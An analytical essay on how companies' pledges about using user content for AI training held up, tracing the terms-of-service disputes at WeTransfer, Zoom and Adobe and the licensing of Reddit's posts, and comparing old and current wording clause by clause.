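# How durable platform data-use pledges proved once AI training became valuable, and what they predict about AI labs' safety commitments

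## What is a data-use pledge, and why did AI training strain it?

A data-use pledge is a public statement by a company that limits what it will do with its users' data or content. Companies make these pledges in terms of service, separate policies and executives' statements. From 2023 on, AI developers wanted the posts, files and conversations on online platforms as training data. Some paid for access, so pledges that had cost platforms nothing began to cost them money. Frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models, have made promises too. Theirs appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities the labs test for and what they will do if they find them. People compare the two kinds of promise because in both, a company sets a limit on itself and keeps the power to rewrite it,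 and the limit is only really tested when keeping it means giving up something valuable.

In July 2025, a dispute arose over a clause in the terms of WeTransfer, a file-transfer service. The 23 June version of WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2025), which applied to new users first and was to bind existing users from 8 August, included a perpetual, transferable licence to users' files. One stated purpose of the licence was to improve "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". PPC Land, a trade news site for digital marketing, reported that artists and designers feared their work would become training material. It also quoted a post-production professional's objection that the licence would conflict with the non-disclosure agreements people in that trade sign with clients. On 15 July, WeTransfer removed the reference to machine learning. It said that it used no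 AI on the files people sent, and that the moderation feature behind the clause "hasn't been built or used in practice".

The remaining licence let WeTransfer use files for "operating, developing, and improving the Service". The Art Newspaper (2025) objected that the company was in effect still claiming a right to use anything sent through it. WeTransfer said the remaining wording closely resembled its older terms. Both can be right because of how a platform's terms fit together.

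### Ownership, licence, change

Most platforms begin by telling users that they own what they upload. In a typical clause, WeTransfer claims no ownership of the content. This settles almost nothing about whether the platform can train AI on it, because owners can still license their files, and the licence grant, usually the next clause, requires them to. Some licence is unavoidable, because a company needs the photographer's permission to store a photograph, copy it to a second server and display it to a friend.

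Companies vary a good deal in how much more than that they take. Dropbox claimed only the "limited rights that are needed to run the Service", in terms that the University of Maryland (2021) collected before the AI boom. Mozilla, after a backlash, limited its licence for the Firefox browser to doing what the user requests, as Wheeler (2025) noted in *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input*. OpenAI's terms are wider. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a comparison of terms across AI coding tools, quotes OpenAI's right to use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". It also quotes the terms of Replit, a coding platform, which explicitly include training large language models on content in public apps. X, formerly Twitter, also named AI training in the update it announced in October 2024, according to *How Do Terms of Service Influence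 Social Media User Dynamics* (2026).

An invented clause makes it easier to see how a licence written for hosting can stretch:

> You keep ownership of everything you upload. You grant us a worldwide, royalty-free licence to host, copy, adapt and analyse your content in order to operate and improve the service.

A lawyer who drafted terms in 2012 letting a company "copy", "adapt" and "analyse" users' documents to improve its service would have been thinking of copying for backups, adapting for thumbnails, and analysing for a search index or spam filter. To build a writing assistant into its product, the company could copy the documents into a dataset, adapt them by cutting the text into fragments a model can process, and analyse them by adjusting the model until it predicts those fragments well. Because the assistant is a feature of the service, the company can argue that this improves the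 service and that the unchanged terms already allow it.

The same clause would not so easily cover a licensing deal, in which a platform gives an AI developer access to its content in return for payment or services. Selling copies to another company hardly improves the platform's own service. A platform making such a deal would want a licence that it can pass on to others, and preferably one that covers more than the existing product. WeTransfer's June 2025 wording had both features and extended to "new technologies or services". A court might not accept the stretched reading of the invented clause, and privacy law may forbid a use that the contract permits.

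WeTransfer's older terms were this broad. *Wetransfer wanted to grab rights to all files*, from heise online, reproduces a version in which users had already licensed the company to scan, index, edit and make derivative works from their files in connection with running, commercialising and improving its services. That version did not mention machine learning. Katie Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told VentureBeat that many updates about AI only state more explicitly what the terms already contained. Where she is right, users get angry only when the new wording makes them aware of a permission they gave years earlier.

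The change clause lets a company alter its terms unilaterally, usually after notice. Companies need such a clause because products and laws change, but its details determine how far users can rely on the other clauses. Too Long Didn't Read's *Terms of Service* (2026) compares WeTransfer's April 2024 terms line by line with its August 2026 terms for US users. In 2024, the company promised to inform users before a material change and to refund the unused part of a subscription to anyone who refused it. The 2026 clause contains neither promise. WeTransfer may now update the terms "in our sole discretion", a new date at the top of the page can serve as notice, and anyone who keeps using the service is taken to have agreed.

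AI developers often change their privacy policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, and 13 of Anthropic's between February 2023 and May 2025.

Many disputes are about whether data use is opt-in or opt-out. Under opt-in, a company uses data only if the user agrees; under opt-out, it uses the data unless the user objects. Users have the same choice either way, but few change the setting. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational agents in which only 7% had opted out of training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that website owners also tend to keep the default. Where a web platform blocked AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried the block, but where owners had to switch it on, at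 most 2.1% did. A company that moves from opt-in to opt-out therefore changes a great deal, even though every user can still choose. Anthropic made this move for its chatbot Claude in August 2025, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Training on user data by default is also common, and *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of six generative AI services, treats it as a known problem in the field.

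### What counts as a promise

Users who complain of a broken promise may mean any of four kinds of promise, one of which is a contract term. Craft CMS, which makes website software, told customers in *Changes to our Terms of Service* that its terms now rule out selling their content or using it to develop or train AI. A customer can cite that term in a legal dispute, and a company that wants to drop it has to do so publicly.

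A policy statement stands outside the contract, on a help page or in a blog post. WeTransfer's *Why do we moderate content*, for example, assures users that the company does not train AI models on their content. It can be unclear whether a statement is part of the contract. WeTransfer's August 2026 terms page includes the line "Your content isn't used to train AI" above the numbered clauses, but the licence clause does not mention AI. Another clause makes applicable policies part of the terms, so a user might argue that the line binds the company.

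An executive's assurance in an interview or social-media post is quicker to make and less precise. It often describes what the company does now, but listeners take it as a promise about the future.

The last of the four is a habit. For years some platforms let anyone download public posts for free, and people built tools and research on the assumption that this would continue. The platforms never promised that it would, so the habit was not a data-use pledge, even if ending it hurts the people who relied on it.

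Terms from 2015 that never mention machine learning contain no pledge about it, and if they grant a broad licence, they may permit it. A ban on training by outsiders is just as easy to mistake for a pledge to users. Reddit's developer terms, quoted in *PETLP* (2025), forbid others to train models on Reddit data without permission, while Reddit reserves the right to license public content itself. This protects the company's asset but promises very little to the people who wrote the posts.

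### Why old posts and files became valuable

Language models learn by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text across trillions of words. Image models learn from enormous numbers of pictures, commonly paired with descriptions. Both depend on the quantity and variety of their data, and the web was the cheapest source. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, report that filtered data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and of Meta's Llama.

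Much of this text came from ordinary users. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues estimated in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that 28% to 40% of the text in three widely used training corpora came from sites that mainly host user contributions, such as forums and blogs. The margins of error are wide, up to 33 percentage points either way in one corpus, but even the low estimates amount to a lot of unpaid writing.

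Before the AI boom, few people thought these archives were worth much. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the New Age of the TOS Rights Grab* says this changed because AI companies had money to spend and faced lawsuits over training on unlicensed work. A platform whose terms already gave it a broad licence could offer its archive with less legal risk, and Reddit was soon making money from its users' posts.

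Chatbot conversations are valuable training data because the web is a poor sample of what people ask an AI to do. Longpre and colleagues compared web text with a set of real ChatGPT conversations. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text in the most important part of one corpus, yet fewer than 1% of the queries seemed to concern news. Over 30% of the conversations asked for stories, role-play or other creative writing, which was scarce in the web data. A company that holds records of real conversations therefore has material its rivals cannot get by crawling the web. Naidu (2026) observed in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* that by 2025 large technology companies had stepped up their collection of data for AI training, including people's interactions with AI.

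### How websites reacted

*Consent in Crisis* is best known for measuring the counter-movement. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Using archived monthly copies from January 2016 to April 2024, they read each site's terms and robots.txt, a text file in which a site tells automated crawlers which pages they may fetch. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive on their list.

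The share of text in the corpora that met that test rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, with the sharp rise starting just after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that sites could block. Terms of service were stricter, restricting crawling for about 45% of C4. A site's terms and its robots.txt often conflicted. For example, a site might forbid crawling in its terms but have no robots.txt.

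The audit forecast that another 2% to 4% of the text would close by April 2025. Later studies mostly count websites instead of text, so they cannot check that figure, but they show where the restrictions are. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a quarter of the thousand most visited sites and 10.6% of the top million blocked OpenAI's training crawler.

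Less popular sites are mostly open to AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, found that only 18 of 569 start-up sites blocked an AI training crawler, though start-ups want to be found. Lawenda's crawl of 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 found opt-out rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings of web platforms and hosting firms accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs.

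I would not read these numbers as a measure of what users want, or of how well platforms treat them.

The site's owner or its hosting firm writes robots.txt, and the people who wrote the posts have no say in it. Sites can also use blocks to bargain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, that block other AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing deals. The file is only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore, and *terms.txt* (2026) notes that it cannot distinguish training from search indexing or set a price.

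### Five outcomes for a pledge

Once a pledge becomes costly to keep, a company can respond in one of five ways. The table uses an invented pledge as an example: "We do not train AI on your files."

| Outcome | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Kept | Leaves the pledge in force and does not train on the files |
| Clarified | Rewords the pledge without allowing itself anything new |
| Narrowed | Keeps the pledge for some users or uses only, for instance for paying customers |
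| Replaced by revision | Withdraws the pledge openly, and only then starts training |
| Breached | Trains on the files while the pledge still stands |

A company that narrows a pledge has an interest in calling the change a clarification. The change narrows the pledge if the new wording allows any use that the old wording ruled out. Sometimes it allows none, and the change only clarifies. In Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025), Kelly Miller, a communications adviser at FTI Consulting, described policies whose legal language was accurate but still left people "potentially misled or suspicious".

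Whether a company revised its pledge or breached it depends on whether it changed the terms before or after using the data. This distinction is least satisfying when new terms cover old material, because someone who uploaded a file under the old pledge may feel cheated even if the company gave proper notice. It is also hard to confirm that a pledge was "kept", since outsiders can read a company's terms but can seldom inspect its training data.

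WeTransfer's case falls into two of the five categories. Until 2025, a plain-language summary above its terms included the line "We'll only do what's needed for our services to work properly", with a warning that the summary did not replace the legal text. The June 2025 licence went well beyond that, but it counts as a revision because WeTransfer published it before acting on it. The company partly withdrew the change within weeks. The no-training pledge that came out of the dispute was still in place in August 2026 and, judging by the wording alone, WeTransfer has kept it.

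## Did Zoom and Adobe go back on a promise?

Zoom, the video-meeting company, had a very similar dispute two years before WeTransfer's, and Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, had one in 2024. Both companies had reworded their terms months before most users noticed. Once users noticed, they feared that the company would train AI on their meetings or artwork, and each company replied with an explicit pledge not to. Neither company's terms had contained a promise about AI training, although many people remember the disputes as broken promises. The record supports the complaint that both companies' terms contained a permission so loosely worded that users could not tell what it allowed.

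### Zoom's terms of March 2023

Zoom's terms did not mention AI until the spring of 2023. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, compared archived copies and concluded that Zoom most likely made the change on 31 March. According to Full Fact's *Can Zoom use your meetings to train AI?* (2023), a copy archived that day did not mention AI, but by 2 April the terms mentioned it twice. CNBC and The Verge wrongly dated the change to late July, when a later version with the same wording took effect.

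The new wording covered two kinds of data in separate clauses. Section 10.2 covered telemetry, diagnostic reports and records of how people use the product, which Zoom called service generated data. Section 10.4 covered customer content, meaning what users say, show, type or upload. If a doctor sees a patient over Zoom, the length of the call is service generated data and the conversation is customer content.

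Under clause 10.2, Zoom owned the service generated data and could use it for any purpose, including training AI models. Customers had to give Zoom any rights they might have in it. The clause also let Zoom compile this data "based on Customer Content", which makes the two harder to tell apart, since a statistic drawn from a conversation might then belong to Zoom. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) thought the data was unlikely to include information that identifies a person, but asked Zoom whether it ever could.

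Section 10.4 was the more serious of the two. Under it, customers kept ownership of their content but granted Zoom a perpetual, transferable licence to it, for purposes that included "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing". This explicitly permitted AI training, which an old hosting licence permits only on a stretched reading.

Zoom gave a much narrower account of what it had wanted. In an August 2023 blog post, summarised by CIO Dive (2023), it said that section 10.2 was meant to establish its ownership of usage data, and section 10.4 to let it offer extra services without disputes over rights. ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion* reports two examples from Smita Hashim, the chief product officer: recording a meeting, and automatically scanning webinar invitations for spam and fraud. Zoom does need some permission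 for both, but neither requires a licence to train models on what people say in meetings.

Hardly anyone noticed the wording for four months. On 6 August a technology blog pointed it out, readers of the forum Hacker News discussed it, and the story spread to X, where one post calling for people to "retire" Zoom drew two million views. Another widely shared post claimed that the terms let AI train on all of a user's data, private conversations included, "unconditionally and irrevocably, with no opt out". Its screenshot showed section 10.2. The irrevocable part of that section concerned telemetry, which the section expressly separates from customer content. The post cited the wrong clause, but the worry about private conversations was fair, because section 10.4 did cover them.

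Zoom responded on 7 August with the blog post that explained the two clauses and described the settings customers could use to refuse to share data. FunnyMonkey, a blog that follows privacy policies, objected that companies can redesign their settings without notice, and that only a sentence in its terms would bind Zoom. The same day, Zoom added a sentence to its terms saying that, "notwithstanding the above", it would not use audio, video or chat content to train its AI models "without your consent".

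This was a real concession. Privacy experts thought the March wording could have let Zoom use such content without asking again, the Associated Press reported in *Zoom says it isn't training AI on calls without consent* (Goldin, 2023). John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the AP that doing so would now violate the terms and expose Zoom to lawsuits.

### Whose consent?

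The remaining doubts were mostly about whom "your" covered. Zoom's contract is with its customer, who may be an employer, a school or whoever set up the call, and most people in a meeting are not that customer.

Zoom had two generative AI features on free trial, one that summarised meetings and one that drafted chat messages. An account owner or administrator decided whether to switch them on. They could use the features without sharing content with Zoom for training, and if they agreed to share, they could change that setting later. Other participants saw a notice that an AI feature was on and that Zoom might use their data for training, and could only stay in the meeting or leave.

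Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Goldin, "how is that really consent?" if the administrator is your boss and your job requires Zoom. Davisson, who had accepted that the sentence bound Zoom, called the caveat misleading because in practice the decision belonged to the organiser. Axios' *Zoom CEO admits mistake as terms-of-service changes raise AI fears* (2023) also raises doubt about whether one person could agree on behalf of an entire organisation. The Mozilla Foundation asked whether people with personal accounts would see a separate request or would agree by accepting the terms when they signed up.

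The sentence also left the scope unclear. It named audio, video and chat, but a meeting can also produce transcripts, whiteboards, polls and shared documents. In remarks that Futurism reproduced, Chris Hart, a privacy lawyer at Foley Hoag, asked whether a transcript made from a video call would still be "fair game".

Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, tried to settle the matter on LinkedIn on 8 August. He blamed the March change on "a process failure internally that we will fix" and wrote that a company which trained AI on customers' content without their consent would be "out of business overnight". In a longer version of the statement, preserved in Washington State University's *Zoom Terms of Service Explained*, Yuan added that several customers had already opted in to sharing their content, but that Zoom had not yet used any of it for training. He also wrote that Zoom would now "never"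 use customers' communications to train its AI models.

Zoom did this in its terms of 11 August. It removed the references to AI from the two disputed clauses and replaced the consent sentence with an unconditional statement that it does not train AI on customers' communications. The list of covered content now included screen sharing, attachments, poll results, whiteboards and reactions, which answered most of Hart's question. The statement applied to third parties' models as well as Zoom's own. The argument over hosts and participants no longer mattered, because the terms ruled out training on meeting content even with consent.

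With this, Zoom gave up training data it had been preparing to use. It had built a consent screen, and some customers had agreed. The first fix would have let Zoom train on those customers' content.

None of these versions applied to all of Zoom's customers. Zoom (2023) said that enterprises, schools and healthcare providers that buy from it directly have their own contracts, which changes to the online terms do not affect. Boise State University told its staff and students the same in *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023), and added that it had no plans to opt in. The online terms therefore mattered most to individuals and small organisations, who had not negotiated their own contracts.

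### Adobe's notice of June 2024

The sentence that caused Adobe the most trouble was already four years old. In terms published in March 2020, Adobe allowed its automated systems to analyse users' content "using techniques such as machine learning" to improve its products. When Adobe (2022) revised the terms, it kept that sentence and added customers' fonts to the material its systems could analyse.

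Adobe next revised its terms on 17 February 2024, according to *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (Thacker, 2024). Under the old Section 2.2, Adobe would "only access, view, or listen to" content in limited ways. Under the new version, it "may" do so "through both automated and manual methods", though still only in limited ways and as the law permits. Adobe did not change the sentence about machine learning. Few users noticed the changes until early June, when a notice appeared as they opened their Adobe apps.

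In the notice, which VentureBeat published, Adobe said it had "clarified" that it might access content by automated and manual methods, "such as for content review", and had changed its rules on inactive accounts and informal disputes. Users who closed the window without clicking "Accept and Continue" could not keep using the apps. AppleInsider objected, in *Adobe's new terms of service unacceptably gives them access*, that people who refused would be locked out but would still be paying unless they cancelled, which could bring a penalty.

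Users who followed the link to section 2.2 found a paragraph that mentioned both machine learning and manual access to their content. Many concluded that Adobe was both watching them and training AI on their work. Either would be a serious problem for professionals who handle clients' unreleased material under confidentiality agreements. The film director Duncan Jones was among those who publicly attacked the terms. VentureBeat observed that, apart from the phrase "machine learning", the terms mentioned AI only to forbid others to train models on Adobe's software.

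Adobe needed three attempts to answer its critics. On 6 June it published a comparison of the old and new wording and said the changes were about moderation, where it had added more human review. It also said it did not train Firefly, its family of image-generating models, on customers' content. When the anger continued, it promised on 10 June to rewrite the terms. In an interview reproduced in TechYes' *Adobe overhauls terms of service update firefly*, the Adobe executive David Wadhwani conceded that the company should have "more proactively narrowed the terms to match what we actually do". Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Coyer and Soni (2024), in *Adobe Responds to AI Fears With Plans for Updated Legal Terms*, that legal terms have to evolve with technology and that the company was learning this.

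The new terms appeared on 18 June. They distinguish local content, which users keep on their own machines, from cloud content, which they upload to Adobe or create with its online services. Adobe's software may open local files so users can edit them, but Adobe does not scan or review local files. Cloud content may go through automated checks for illegal or abusive material, with human review in limited circumstances, such as when someone reports a file. Adobe does not train generative AI models on either kind of content, with one exception.

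Adobe also added plain-English summaries that are not legally binding, but the pledge against training appears in the binding clauses too. Even so, Thacker reported that most of the 500 or more replies to Adobe's announcement were negative. Some users thought the new terms came too late, and some did not believe them. Thacker attributed the reaction partly to older grievances, such as Adobe's move to subscription-only licensing.

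### The exception for Adobe Stock

The exception is pictures that people submit to Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators sell licences to their work. Adobe trained Firefly on these pictures, together with openly licensed images and works whose copyright had expired. This let it market Firefly to businesses as legally safer than models trained on pictures from across the web.

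Contributors also complained, because Adobe had trained on their pictures without asking for their explicit consent and they could not opt out afterwards. Adobe said its marketplace terms already permitted the training, and it paid a bonus to contributors whose pictures it used.

Of the groups in these two disputes, the contributors seem to me to have the strongest case on the facts. Their pictures did go into the model, whereas Adobe denied using Photoshop users' work in the way those users feared. This doesn't mean Adobe broke a promise to the contributors, since no earlier promise against such a use has come to light. But someone who uploaded photographs before Firefly existed was agreeing to let Adobe sell copies to designers and publishers, and could hardly have had an image generator in mind. The bonus compensates contributors for the use but doesn't give them a chance to refuse it.

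The 2024 exception refers to content "you choose to submit" to the marketplace, without distinguishing new contributors from earlier ones. A photographer who joins today knows about the training when making that choice, because the terms disclose it in advance, but earlier contributors chose before Adobe had told them what submitting would involve.

### Was there a promise to break?

Neither company's terms contained a pledge against AI training before the dispute. Zoom's terms did not mention AI until the end of March 2023. Adobe's had permitted machine-learning analysis since at least 2020 and did not mention generative models. The Mozilla Foundation thought Zoom's change was out of character for a company with a fairly good record on privacy, and people don't expect a meeting service to train AI on their meetings. But Zoom had never pledged not to, so it did not break a promise.

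It is harder to establish whether either company trained on customers' content, because almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A Zoom spokesperson told Full Fact that the company had not done so, even while its terms appeared to allow it, and that its two AI features relied on data Zoom had bought, created or found in the public domain. FunnyMonkey had raised the possibility that Zoom rewrote its terms in March to cover something it was already doing, but no evidence for this has emerged. Yuan's remark about the customers who had opted in makes the denial somewhat more believable, since Zoom could have used their content openly and he had no obvious reason to hide it.

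Adobe's denial covers only generative models, the kind that produce new pictures or text. It doesn't cover other AI, such as models that learn to sort photographs or recommend tools. Adobe told VentureBeat that it does access users' content to run certain cloud features, and its terms had long allowed machine-learning analysis to improve its products, so the denial doesn't mean that no machine learning touched customers' files.

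If both denials are true, neither company breached a pledge. Zoom gave itself a new permission, while Adobe reworded an existing one. Adobe's new wording reflected an increase in human review but gave the company no new right to train AI. Both companies notified users poorly. Zoom's new terms had been in place for four months before most customers heard about them. Adobe told its users more than three months late, in a pop-up that explained very little and that they could not decline.

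If Zoom had trained a model on meetings in June 2023, its published terms would have allowed it. Users were exposed because no promise existed, and we would miss that if we looked only for broken promises.

The backlash led both companies to make stronger pledges than they had before. Zoom at first had no stated policy on AI training, then gave itself broad permission to train on customer data, then required consent, and finally ruled it out entirely. The last two changes came within five days. Adobe turned what had been only a description of how it built Firefly into a contract term. In 2025, WeTransfer similarly replaced an unclear clause with an explicit statement against training.

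I think the companies made these pledges so willingly mainly because they gave up little by doing so. Wadhwani's remark about matching the terms to "what we actually do" implies that Adobe could narrow them without stopping anything. It already had a library of stock pictures to train on. Zoom had other data, and it was working with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, so it did not have to build every model itself. Each company mainly gave up the option of using customers' content later. Keeping that option meant alarming paying customers who could leave, and Zoom's enterprise business alone brought in 57% of its revenue. A company that already depended on its users' content for training would find such a pledge much harder to make.

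### The wording in 2026

Zoom's pledge has lasted more than three years with its wording unchanged. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, last captured Zoom's terms on 21 October 2026, and they were still dated 11 August 2023 (*Zoom Terms of Service*, 2026). ConductAtlas' *Zoom Will Not Use Content to Train AI Models* (2026) reproduces the pledge as it stood in July, and it matches the 2023 sentence word for word.

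Adobe's promise has also lasted. Its general terms (Adobe, 2025), which took effect on 3 October 2025 and were still on its website in August 2026, repeat the June 2024 promise not to train generative models on local or cloud content, apart from submissions to Adobe Stock. Under another clause, Adobe may not pass its rights in users' content to anyone else for that purpose unless the user asks, for instance by ordering a custom model.

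The table compares these versions with the terms that set off the disputes.

| Material | Terms when the dispute broke out | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom meetings, chats and attachments | Licence includes AI training | No training of Zoom's or third parties' models |
| Zoom usage data | Zoom owns it and may train AI on it | Zoom owns it; the clause does not mention training |
| Adobe customers' files | Machine-learning analysis allowed; nothing on generative AI | No training of generative models; analysis of cloud files unless the user opts out |
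| Text prompts from Adobe's non-paying users | Adobe may use them "for any purpose" | Broad licence only for work submitted to a gallery |
| Pictures on Adobe Stock | Adobe trains Firefly on them | Exempt from the pledge |

The row on usage data shows that Zoom's no-training pledge covers only communications. The clause on service generated data in Zoom's current terms is much shorter than the old 10.2 and no longer refers to AI or to compiling data from customer content. But Zoom still owns the data, and nothing in these clauses stops it from training a model on how people use its product. Zoom's beta services have separate terms.

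Yuan's promise also went further than the contract. He wrote that Zoom would "never" train on customers' communications. In the contract, Zoom states only that it "does not use" them for this, and a clause allows it to change the terms. Customers can rely on that wording until Zoom changes it, but anyone who wanted to hold Zoom to "never" would have to argue from an executive's LinkedIn post.

The row on prompts is the only one where a pledge has clearly expanded. Adobe (2024) put separate terms for generative features into effect on 4 June 2024, two days before its first blog post about the dispute. They gave the company a perpetual licence to text prompts from people without a paid subscription, and to the resulting pictures. The licence covered "any purpose", which is wide enough to include training, although Adobe's own example was that it might show them to other users. The separate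 terms prevail where they conflict with the general terms, so non-paying users had reason to doubt whether the new pledge protected their prompts. By April 2026, Adobe (2026) had dropped that licence and kept only one for work that people submit to a gallery it hosts. Because the old licence was irrevocable, Adobe presumably still holds it for prompts that people typed while it was in force.

Adobe also still analyses customers' cloud files by default. Its general terms now call this "Content Analytics" and describe it as internal analysis of how people use the products and of characteristics such as file type. Users can opt out, except while they use a beta version. The phrase that alarmed people in 2024, "techniques such as machine learning", is gone from section 2.2 but remains in the privacy policy's description of the analysis, which links to the opt-out (Adobe, 2026). The practice that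 users objected to has largely continued, though Adobe now explains more clearly what it excludes.

Adobe's apps now also offer models from other developers. Under the April 2026 terms, the developer's own terms apply when a customer uses one of these models. Adobe's promise covers only its own conduct, so a careful user would also have to read the developer's terms to find out what it may do with their material.

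Whether Adobe kept its promise to business customers is less clear. In its 2025 licensing terms for generative features, Adobe (2025) promised not to train generative models on a business customer's data without written consent, except for that customer's sole benefit. The 2026 version (Adobe, 2026) omits this clause and refers instead to the customer data provisions in the customer's wider agreement. The promise may have moved there, so the omission does not show that Adobe withdrew it. A business that relied on the 2025 clause would want to check its wider agreement.

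Keeping these pledges may have required Zoom to give up less than the growth of AI would suggest, because it can still build products that use customers' conversations without training models on them. At its conference in October 2026, Zoom announced a system that helps employees and AI agents draw on a company's past Zoom discussions, according to EconoTimes' *Zoom Plans AI Rollout Across Workflows Through First Quarter of 2027* (2026). Old meetings have plainly become more valuable, and an assistant can look up last month's meeting and answer a question about it without anyone training a model on the recording. Zoom repeats the no-training pledge in its white paper *Data governance and privacy*, then adds that AI features "must use certain content to provide the service".

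## What happened when Reddit and Stack Overflow licensed their users' posts?

Reddit and Stack Overflow had much more to gain from their users' content than Zoom or Adobe did. Reddit hosts more than 100,000 discussion forums, called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions. Nearly everything of value on both sites is text that unpaid people wrote, and both companies sold AI developers access to it.

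Neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow had promised its users that it would not license their posts. Reddit had let outsiders copy posts for free, but only by custom, whereas Stack Overflow had required its users to publish their answers under a public licence that nobody can revoke.

### What Reddit had promised

Reddit's user agreement has long given the company a very broad licence to users' posts. The licence is perpetual and irrevocable, and Reddit may pass its rights on to partners. Reddit therefore had the permission it needed for a licensing deal years before AI developers began seeking text. Later versions of the agreement name AI training as a use the licence covers.

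From 2008, Reddit did let anyone write software that fetched posts for free through its API, a channel through which one program requests data from another. Moderators built tools on it to catch spam, and researchers used it to study online communities. Reddit had no official phone app until 2016, so many people read the site on their phones through outside developers' apps. AI developers could also collect posts for free.

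Christian Selig, who made the popular iPhone app Apollo, says Reddit gave him something closer to a promise. He wrote in June 2023 that a Reddit representative had told him in January that the company had no plans to change the API that year, and that any change was probably years away. This is Selig's own account of a private call, and a company can change its plans. But Selig sold yearly subscriptions and expected to owe about $250,000 in refunds when the app closed.

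### The price of access

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would start charging heavy users of its API, and at the end of May it told developers the price would be 24 cents per thousand requests. Apollo, a third-party Reddit app, was making about seven billion requests a month, which would have cost roughly $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. Its developer, Christian Selig, pointed out that the image-hosting site Imgur charged him $166 for 50 million requests, while Reddit would charge $12,000 for the same number.

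Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, defended the charge by arguing that Reddit could no longer subsidise commercial companies that used its data on a large scale, and that it should not give its archive away to some of the world's richest companies.

The first argument is partly reasonable. Reddit paid for the servers that answered Apollo's requests, and it earned no advertising revenue when people read the site in Apollo, which did not show its ads. Selig had said he was willing to pay something. But hosting costs only justify a price related to those costs, and the comparison with Imgur suggests that Reddit was charging for much more than bandwidth.

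The second argument was about AI developers, many of whom had already trained on Reddit's posts. A new charge could not recover those copies, but it could make the same companies pay for newer posts, which their models need in order to cover recent products and events. In *Reddit’s reported $60 million data deal with Google* (2024), Robison concluded that Reddit had restricted its API because it knew large technology companies would pay. That may well be right, but it does not explain why Apollo, which was not training models, had to pay so much. Reddit went on to sell its data to AI developers under separately negotiated contracts, so it could have charged them without pricing apps out.

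### The blackout

On 12 June 2023, moderators of more than 8,000 subreddits made their forums private in protest. They had planned to protest for 48 hours, but some continued for much longer. Huffman told his staff that the protest would pass. Reddit then warned moderators who kept their subreddits closed that it could replace them, and most of the forums reopened within weeks.

Reddit did not lower the price. Apollo and several other apps closed on 30 June, while a few survived by charging their users a subscription. Reddit exempted non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, such as blind users who use screen readers, and kept free access for moderation tools and light non-commercial use. In September 2024 it made another blackout much harder to organise by requiring moderators to get its approval before turning a public subreddit private.

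Zoom, which had paying customers to lose, had given in to its critics within a week. Reddit's moderators could close a forum, but they could not take its archive or its readers with them, and Reddit could reopen it under new moderators. The protesters were also mostly defending third-party apps, so Reddit could still have sold their posts to AI developers even if it had met all their demands.

### The licensing deals

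Reddit filed to sell shares to the public in February 2024 and announced a licensing deal with Google the same day, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Google would pay a reported $60 million a year and could train its models on Reddit's posts. Reddit would use Google's AI tools to improve its search.

Reddit told investors in its share prospectus that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over the next two to three years, according to the 404 Media article *Reddit*. That was a lot of money for a company that had lost $90.8 million in 2023 on revenue of $804 million. Google would account for $120 million to $180 million of the total at the reported rate of $60 million a year, so Reddit presumably had other buyers as well. Reddit also wrote that it was "in the early stages of monetizing our user base".

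The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent Reddit a letter on 14 March 2024 about its "sale, licensing, or sharing" of users' content for AI training. Reddit's shares began trading a week later. Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* reported that, according to a former official at the agency, other companies had received similar letters. It added that the letter did not mean a formal investigation would follow.

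Reddit replied that the technology was new, that the agency's interest was unsurprising and that the company had not treated anyone unfairly or deceptively. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who had also criticised Zoom's terms, disagreed. He said in The Record's *FTC investigating Reddit plan to sell user content for AI model training* that Reddit was completely subverting the expectations of its users, who went there "for discussion and enjoyment" and often wrote about very personal matters.

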